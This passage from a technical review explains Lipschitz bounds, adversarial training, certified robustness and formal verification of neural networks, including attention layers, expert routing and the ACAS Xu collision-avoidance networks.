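- For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they measured slopes at adversarially altered images instead of the originals. The largest slope rose by at most 4.5%, and in some networks it fell.
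- Adding random noise to the examples of MNIST1D made little difference.

This is good evidence about the inputs a network normally receives and the regions around them, which is what Khromov and Singh mean by the "effective" Lipschitz constant. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because every check used a finite sample and the adversarial search looked for high loss, which isn't the same as a steep slope. A million points cover a square at intervals of 0.01, but no feasible sample could cover 150,528 input dimensions that densely, so all of these tests would miss a steep region that was narrow enough. Scaman and Virmaux had already measured a slope of 38 on the data for a ten-layer network trained on MNIST, and found a slope of 108 by randomised search elsewhere in the input space.

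A factor of three is still trivial next to $10^{40}$, so the upper bound is little evidence that networks are wildly jagged. But the lower bound can't serve as a certificate, because dividing the margin by a slope that may be too small gives a distance that may be too large, and the label could change well within that distance.

Nor are the measured slopes gentle. The smallest that Khromov and Singh report for their CIFAR-10 networks is about 106. By the same formula as for AlexNet, a slope of that size could wipe out a margin of 10 within

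$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2} \times 106} \approx 0.07$$

in the units of the network's input. Slopes this ordinary are quite enough to produce blind spots, without any help from the astronomical upper bound.

### Wider networks and wrong labels

One might expect a network with more coefficients to fit its data in a more contorted way. Up to a point it does. As a network gets wider, its loss on test data often falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes roughly where the network has as many coefficients as there are training examples and can only just fit them all. Khromov and Singh found that the slopes follow the same curve. These are the lower bounds for some of their CIFAR-10 networks, each from a single training run on 50,000 images:

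| Width (channels) | Coefficients | Largest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |

At a width of 40, the slope fell to 106, a seventh of the highest value in these runs. A common explanation is that a network with barely enough coefficients has few ways to fit every example, and those fits tend to be jagged. A much larger network has many ways to do it, and training tends to settle on a smoother one. Khromov and Singh suggest that this may be why deliberately penalizing the Lipschitz constant has had limited practical effect, though they found that it can reduce the peak.

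Wrong labels in the training data make networks less smooth. Suppose that two nearly identical photographs, 0.5 apart, are labeled "cat" and "dog", and that the network learns both labels with a margin of 10. The cat score minus the dog score must then fall from 10 to −10 over that distance, so somewhere between the two photographs its slope is at least 40 in magnitude.

Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The network's slopes rose with the amount of shuffling as long as it could memorise the wrong labels, and fell once there were too many for it to fit. When the labels are completely random, the best prediction is the same for every input, so the ideal function is flat. A falling Lipschitz constant can therefore be a sign that the network has learned nothing. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrow ones.

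### Tighter estimates and what they cost

Much of the gap between the bounds comes from taking each layer's norm separately. For the maximum norm, Pintore and Després prove that one can replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together first, and take the norm only at the end:

$$L \le \big\|\, |W_\ell|\,|W_{\ell-1}| \cdots |W_0| \,\big\|_\infty.$$

In the example with $A$ and $B$, this gives exactly 1 instead of $10^{40}$. But taking absolute values ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, which is common in real networks. Pintore and Després combine the idea with an older one to get a sharper bound, which was exact on a test network whose Lipschitz constant they knew.

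A more powerful approach is semidefinite programming, a type of matrix optimisation that computers can solve reliably. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced one such method, LipSDP, which handles all the layers in one calculation. On networks trained on MNIST, its bounds almost equalled the true Lipschitz constant.

The matrix in that calculation grows with the network's depth, so time and memory become a problem. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaces part of the optimisation with formulas. Another faster method, ECLipsE, gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). Khromov and Singh used the crude product because the tighter estimates available when they wrote would have limited them to small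 datasets such as MNIST or, at most, CIFAR-10.

Local Lipschitz constants are easier to compute. A ReLU network is exactly linear close to most inputs, so its Lipschitz constant there is the norm of its Jacobian. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that local constants can be computed quickly to any accuracy over small enough distances, but that the usual methods for bounding them become uninformative over large regions. How small the distance must be depends on the network, and it may be smaller than the distance an engineer cares about.

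Even a perfect estimate would not make a network stable. Brau and colleagues observe that ordinary training does nothing to push the decision boundary away from the data, so a better estimate does not guarantee a large certificate.

### Attention layers

Language models and many newer image networks use attention layers, for which the product of norms does not exist at all. An attention layer receives a sequence of vectors, one for each word fragment or patch of an image. It replaces each vector by a weighted average of the whole sequence, with more weight on the vectors that match it best. If each vector is a single number, the layer computes

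$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ comes from the weights. Everything here is continuous. But Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the slope has no upper limit. At $x_i = 0$, the output $f_i$ changes with $x_i$ at the rate

$$a \operatorname{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N},$$

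and the variance of the inputs can be as large as one likes.

For $a = 1$ and the sequence $(0, s, -s)$, the slope at the first position is $(2s^2+1)/3$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. When $s = 100$, raising the first number from 0 to 0.05 moves the output from 0 to about 99, because nearly all of the weight shifts to $s$. The function is still continuous, like $x^2$. Kim and colleagues warn that training can become unstable when some inputs are near zero and others are large.

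Limiting the inputs restores a finite constant. If every number must lie between 0 and 1, for example, the variance cannot exceed 1/4. The constant then depends on the permitted range. Luo and colleagues describe bounds that grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

Most language models already limit the inputs through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

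$$x \mapsto \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The normalised output has a bounded length, so an attention layer after it has a finite Lipschitz constant. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and keeps the slope of the normalisation finite. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common choice, that slope can still reach about 316 when the entries are nearly equal. Multiplying such factors over dozens of layers gives a bound that is finite but no more useful than the one for ResNet-50.

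Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention layer so that its weights depend on the distance between vectors and both sides of the comparison use the same matrix. The Lipschitz constant of this layer is finite for all inputs, and their upper bound on it in the Euclidean norm grows with sequence length $N$ as $\sqrt{N}\log N$. For standard attention in a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh could report only lower bounds.

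### Jumps in deployed models

The score functions discussed so far are all continuous, but those of some models in everyday use are not. Many large language models contain layers made up of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each word fragment to the few experts with the highest routing scores. The routing scores vary continuously, but picking the highest is an argmax, so the choice of experts jumps for the same reason that a label does.

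Suppose the router uses one expert at a time and multiplies its output by the probability the router gave it. At a tie between two experts, both probabilities are 0.5. If one expert returns 1 and the other returns 3, the layer's output jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 as the input crosses the tie. The layer therefore has no Lipschitz constant, not even a local one at the tie. Measuring Jacobians would not reveal the jump, because the slope can be gentle on both sides of it. Blending the outputs of all the experts would remove the jump, but it would require running every expert, which the router is there to avoid.

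Rounding causes smaller jumps in every model. In a quantized network that stores values between −1 and 1 in 256 levels, a value jumps by about 0.008 when it moves from one level to the next, and later layers may enlarge the jump. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, but more finely.

Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In the common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are spaced 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050.

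This matters because a server usually processes requests from several users in a batch, and its software may add numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. The same input can then get slightly different scores depending on what other users sent. The dependence can be larger with expert routing, since some systems limit how many fragments each expert accepts from a batch and reject the rest. Such a program does not compute a function of its input alone, so it can be locally unstable even at distance zero.

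A large margin between the top two scores protects against most of this. If the top score leads by 5, a rounding difference of 0.01 doesn't change the decision. Only near-ties are at risk, and they are rare in any single decision, but a language model makes a decision for every word fragment it writes. Even when it always picks the fragment with the highest score, a near-tie early in an answer can change the rest of the text, because each choice depends on the fragments already written. Neocleous and Schizas's 2014 comparison with chaotic systems fits this feedback loop much better than it fits a single pass through an image classifier.

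### What counts as a nearby text

Continuity is trivial for texts because they change in discrete steps. The same is true of image files, which store whole grey levels, although a mathematical model of a photograph can allow a change of a thousandth of a grey level. To ask whether a language model is stable, one first has to decide which texts are close to each other.

The mathematically convenient way to measure the distance between two texts is to use the vectors that the model uses to represent words. Slopes and norms then work as before, but nearly all the points between two words don't correspond to any text that someone could type. Counting changed letters or words avoids this problem, but a small edit can reverse a text's meaning. "Take the tablets with alcohol" and "Never take the tablets with alcohol" differ by one word, and a model that treated them alike would be dangerous. Researchers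 can usually assume that a tiny change to an image doesn't change its true class, but they can't assume the same for edits to a text.

For reliability, the relevant neighbours of a text are other texts that mean the same thing. Sameness of meaning is a human judgement rather than a norm, so it has no corresponding Lipschitz constant. Testers have to collect rewordings and check that people agree on their meaning. The natural counterpart of robust accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording tried. Like empirical robust accuracy, this share can fall but not rise as testers try more wordings.

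Average accuracy can hide how much a model's correctness depends on the wording of a question. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in each of five wordings, so its average accuracy is 80%. If it fails on the same questions every time, it answers 80% of the questions correctly in all five wordings. If its failures are independent from one wording to the next, it answers only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, correctly in all five.

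A tester also has to separate the effect of wording from two other sources of variation. Many systems choose their words partly at random, and batching can change the scores, so repeating the identical question may produce a different answer. Only disagreement beyond the amount seen with identical questions is due to the wording. An automatic marker that accepts only one exact phrase may also count a reworded correct answer as wrong, which makes the model look more sensitive than it is.

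## 2017 to 2026: training and building networks to be smooth

Ordinary training rewards a network for classifying its examples correctly, but not for keeping the decision boundary away from them. Researchers have tried to correct this by training networks on attacked images, building networks whose slope cannot exceed a known limit, and averaging a network's answers over random noise. Training on attacked images has raised accuracy against tested attacks on CIFAR-10 from close to zero to about 75%, but it does not guarantee robustness. Limiting the slope and averaging over noise both provide certificates of robustness, but those for slope-limited networks cover only changes too small for people to see.

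### Training on attacked images

Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017, as *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $J$ for the training loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the designer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. On CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is 8 grey levels out of 255.

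Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so designers run a short attack instead. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random perturbation and move every value in the image by 2 grey levels in the direction that raises the loss, then pull any value that exceeds the limit back to it. They take ten such steps and train the network on the result. Each round of training then takes about nine times as much computation.

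A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the allowed perturbations fill a cube with $2^{3072}$ corners, and the attack tests about ten points in it. The loss it finds can't be higher than the true maximum and may be much lower. As Brau and colleagues point out, training therefore lowers an underestimate of the worst loss, so it gives no guarantee.

According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested over 50 defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and found that in most cases the original tests had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. Gradient masking can inflate scores in this way. It makes the slope of the loss around an image misleading, so attacks that follow the slope miss existing errors. *Auto-ART* notes that even TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can cause gradient masking under some settings.

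In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from a previous record of about 71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a later network with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson's network first. The later network uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after training that blocks small variations of each internal value around its average.

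If this step leaves larger variations unchanged, the internal value jumps at the edge of the blocked band, so the network with the best robustness score would have a discontinuous score function. The band is also perfectly flat, which could make an attack that follows slopes less effective. I am therefore more cautious about the 75.28% than about most such scores.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million coefficients on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with a formula whose simplest form is

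$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of coefficients and $D$ the number of images. However large both become, the loss $E$ remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction stretches the trend about a billionfold and is a rough guide at best.

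A small test with people gave a similar limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The team classed 727 of these as invalid because the attack had hidden the object or drawn a different one. Assuming people would also correctly label every image the network got right, their average score would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score only to 79.49%, because most of its errors are on images people can still recognise.

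### Networks with a fixed slope

A certificate needs a known Lipschitz constant $L$ for the score function. Suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $v = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$. By the definition of $L$,

$$\|v\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Let class $i$ have the highest score at $x$, and let $j$ be any other class. The lead of $i$ over $j$ shrinks by $v_j - v_i$. For a given length of $v$, the lead shrinks most when one score falls by some amount $t$, the other rises by $t$, and nothing else changes. The length of $v$ is then $\sqrt{2}\,t$ and the lead shrinks by $2t$, so in general

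$$v_j - v_i \le \sqrt{2}\,\|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The lead was at least the margin $m(x)$, so the label cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certificate. Computing it takes a single run of the network, but it is useless if $L$, the product of the layer norms, is in the hundreds of thousands, as it was for AlexNet. Designers therefore build each layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1.

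Dividing each weight matrix by its norm would achieve this, but at a high price. The matrix with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal becomes one with 1 and 0.01, and two such layers shrink the weaker direction by a factor of 10,000. Differences between classes that lie in that direction almost vanish, and the margin goes with them. An orthogonal matrix, one with $W^\top W = I$, avoids the problem because it preserves every distance:

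$$\|Wx - Wy\|_2^2 = (x-y)^\top W^\top W (x-y) = \|x-y\|_2^2.$$

Training normally adjusts each weight freely, which would soon spoil this property. One remedy, which Luo and colleagues describe among others, is to let training adjust a free matrix $\theta$ and compute the weights from it. Subtracting the transpose gives $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, which changes sign when transposed. The layer then uses

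$$W = \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots$$

The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so $W$ is orthogonal whatever numbers $\theta$ contains. For example,

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.5 \\ 1.3 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & -0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix},$$

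which is a rotation by 0.8 radians, or about 46°.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, apply the same idea to each update instead. They start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by $\exp(A)$ for a small $A$ at every training step, so the result stays orthogonal. Because $A$ is small, they need only the first few terms of the series for $\exp(A)$. The omitted terms leave tiny errors, so once per pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

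Their network represents an image as a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each. It is a stack of identical blocks, usually 32, which work as follows:

1. Add a learned number at each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart. Two images shift by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
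3. Move a quarter of the channels by one position, in equal parts up, down, left and right. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. This only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances, but it lets neighbouring positions exchange information.
4. Multiply by $R^\top$ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a constant to each channel.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values. This can bring two numbers closer together but never move them further apart.

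No step increases the distance between two images, so neither does the whole block. Image networks normally mix neighbouring positions with convolutions, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, their network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. They also leave out attention layers, whose slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the usual type of network with attention, that anyone has certified at comparable distances.

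Fixing the slope doesn't produce large margins by itself, so the training loss has to ask for them. A simple choice is the hinge loss,

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - m(x)\big),$$

where $m(x)$ is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero only when the network is right and has a certificate of at least $\varepsilon$. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, the network needs a margin of 0.2. An ordinary network could meet such a target by scaling up its scores, but a network with a fixed $L$ has to move the decision boundary away.

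Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ has a margin of only 0.34, which guarantees that the boundary is at least about 0.24 away, more than three times as far as the ResNet's. The comparison covers a single image, so it may not be typical.

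### How far the certificates reach

Two recent designs, BRONet and LipNeXt, give a good idea of current performance. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections. The table shows the results Hu and colleagues report for both designs, as percentages of test images. All distances are Euclidean, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

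| Images and network | Correct when unaltered | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, with generated training images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
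| ImageNet, BRONet, with generated training images | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for distance 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

These distances are tiny. Changing one colour value in one pixel by 36 grey levels is already a change of 36/255, or 0.14. Brightening an entire CIFAR-10 image by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change with a Euclidean norm of 0.22, so the certificates at 36/255 don't cover it. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the same brightening has a norm of 1.52. That is beyond even the certificates at distance 1, which exist for fewer than a quarter of the ImageNet test images. The changes that made AlexNet misclassify images as "ostrich" were about 18 times as large as 36/255.

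Networks may be stable well beyond what their certificates guarantee. Bunzel's data include 20 adversarially trained networks that researchers had attacked on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Their average robust accuracy was 76.4%, while the best certified figure in the table at a slightly smaller distance (108/255, or about 0.42) is 55.8%. Some of the gap may come from errors the attacks missed and some from overly cautious certificates, and the comparison can't separate the two.

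More data helps, but slowly. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified robust accuracy by about 5%. If this means percentage points and the trend continued, a gain of 35 points would take seven doublings, or 128 times as much data. Larger networks also help if they have enough data. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as large without adding images, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%.

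### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. It takes any classifier $f$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The label of the smoothed classifier then cannot change within

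$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and votes of 99% and 1%, the certificate is 1.16.

The method works because a small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the vote shares barely change, even if $f$ itself has abrupt jumps. Brau and colleagues state this as a Lipschitz bound. For any classifier, $\Phi^{-1}$ of each vote share changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$. The bound therefore also covers networks with attention, rounding or expert routing, for which multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants fails.

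With two classes, the formula becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the same expression Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance from an image to the nearest error. They assumed the original classifier's boundary was flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so researchers estimate them from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, this shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the certificate to about $3.2\sigma$. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the limit to just $3.8\sigma$. More noise gives larger certificates for the same vote, but it makes the images harder to classify. Some researchers therefore remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator,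 before classifying.

Hu and colleagues, who work on the rival approach, say the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. They add that up to 0.1% of certificates may be wrong, and conclude that the method is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. The number of runs is the stronger objection, because processing 30 camera frames a second at 10,000 runs per frame would take 300,000 runs a second. The error rate is a weaker objection, because a wrong certificate does harm only if a perturbation also changes the label, and safety standards such as IEC 61508 already express their targets as failure rates.

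### Does smoothness cost accuracy?

In practice, adversarial training has so far reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The adversarially trained ones were less accurate on these images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the usual maximum-norm limit and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only pairs with the same design. Only two of the 184 beat their counterpart, both by less than half a point. The comparison may understate the loss of accuracy, since some of the robust networks also trained on millions of generated images.

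Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that limiting a classifier's slope need not make it less accurate, contrary to the common view. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant $L$ lowers the constant to 1 without changing any label, so a network with limited slope can produce any decision boundary that a network with a finite $L$ can.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy, because the rescaled network misclassifies exactly the same inputs. Accuracy falls when training also requires a minimum distance between the inputs and the decision boundary. LipNeXt's results on ImageNet fit this explanation. Both versions have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the one trained for a distance of 36/255 classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the one trained for a distance of 1 only 41.0%. The limit on the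 slope is the same for both, so it can't account for the 16-point difference.

Whether some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable is a theoretical question, but part of it clearly came from poor designs. Among networks trained without generated images, a 2021 design listed by Hu and colleagues classified 74.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 61.4% at radius 36/255. LipNeXt improves both figures by more than 10 percentage points.

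Robust networks still make more errors on ordinary images, which matters for safety because a misread ordinary image can be as dangerous as an attacked one. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy on Bunzel's list gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, while the best ordinary network gets 0.5% wrong. A designer who chose the robust network would accept nearly 13 times as many errors on ordinary images to gain protection against small changes, which is worthwhile only if such changes are common or someone is making them on purpose.

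## 2017 to 2026: proving that a network is stable around given inputs

Designers who don't want to give up accuracy for robustness can train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it is stable. Verification means either proving that a stated property holds over a whole region of inputs or finding an input that violates it. In 2017 this often took hours for aircraft networks with 300 neurons. The same checks now take seconds, and the best tools can prove or disprove most of the properties they are tested on for some image networks with millions of coefficients. But a proof covers only the region that someone chose, usually concerns a single decision, and often assumes exact arithmetic.

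### An aircraft table becomes 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers computed the best advisory for many situations in advance and stored the results in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that a set of small networks could replace the table and needed less than 3 megabytes.

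Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers used nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and five outputs. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the usual convention is to choose the highest.

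Like Zakrzewski's fuel-tank network, these networks replace a table that people already trust. His grid method could handle their five inputs, but it also needs a tight bound on the slope, and multiplying the norms of seven weight matrices would probably give a bound too loose to be useful. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a continuous network can still give a wrong advisory between the tested situations.

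### Splitting neurons into cases

A ReLU neuron is either active, when it passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Within each case it is linear, and linear constraints are easy to solve. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input $x$ and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(x, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(-x, 0), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

(They say that the output always equals the input. By their own equations it is the absolute value of $x$, which is the same only when $x$ isn't negative.)

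Suppose we want to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5 whenever $x$ is between −1 and 1. We look for a violation in each combination of cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | $x$, at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | $-x$, at most 1 |
| Active | Active | only 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | only 0 | 0 |

No case allows an output of 1.5, so the property holds for every real number in the range, including those between grid points.

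Each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, therefore splits a neuron into its two cases only as a last resort. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints, by letting neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairing them one at a time.

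For example, Reluplex can check whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The two neurons' results must add up to the output, so it raises the first neuron's result to 0.5. That neuron's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the program raises the input to 0.5, and $x$ with it. The second neuron's input is now −0.5, so its result of zero satisfies the rule. The search ends at $x = 0.5$ without any splitting.

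Reluplex splits a neuron only after trying to repair it five times. On the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons often narrowed the ranges of the others enough that none of those needed splitting.

No such trick is likely to work on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete. They showed that a network can encode any puzzle of the type called 3-SAT, which asks whether one can set variables to true or false so that every clause, a list of three conditions, contains at least one true condition. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron is enough to check a clause:

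$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

Each clause outputs 1 if any of its conditions is true and 0 if none is. Finding an input for which every clause outputs 1 solves the 3-SAT puzzle, so verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the aircraft networks. The table shows six of them, with the total time for the checks that finished.

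| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
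| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network checked | – |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

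Most of these properties are stronger than local stability. Each covers a class of encounters and specifies the right answer, so proving it rules out advisories that are stable but wrong, as well as blind spots.

The last refutation exposed a real discrepancy with the original table. Simulations had also found it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations of the second property reflected the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable. A counterexample shows that a network violates a written requirement, but people still have to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

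Katz and colleagues also tested local stability at five arbitrary inputs of one network, measuring distance with the maximum norm. Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an input with a different advisory within 0.05 of the first input, and ten minutes to prove that there was none within 0.025. It took four hours to prove that the network was stable within 0.1 of the fifth input.

At the same time, Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and others presented a way to verify image classifiers in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. According to Katz and colleagues, the method replaces the infinitely many points near an image with a finite set, checks that they all get the same label, and repeats this layer by layer. It is not limited to ReLU networks, but its proofs hold only if the finite sets truly represent the regions around them, an assumption Reluplex does not need.

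### Bounds instead of cases

An approach that takes less computation is to calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer. In the example, $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5, because it includes the case where both neurons output 1, which can't happen for any single $x$.

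Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping track of $x$. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(z, 0)$ is never above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both neurons gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. In general, the bound won't be exact. At $z = 0$ the line is at 0.5 but the neuron's output is 0, and such gaps can add up from layer to layer. If the final bound is good enough, it proves the property; otherwise, the property may still be true.

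The leading tools therefore combine the two methods in an approach called branch and bound. They try linear bounds first. If these fail, they split a neuron into its active and inactive cases, or divide the input region in two, and recalculate the bounds for each part. The bounds get tighter with every split because a neuron known to be active or inactive is exactly linear.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

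A year after Reluplex, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reported that verification techniques either worked on small networks or gave approximate answers. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has tracked their progress since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

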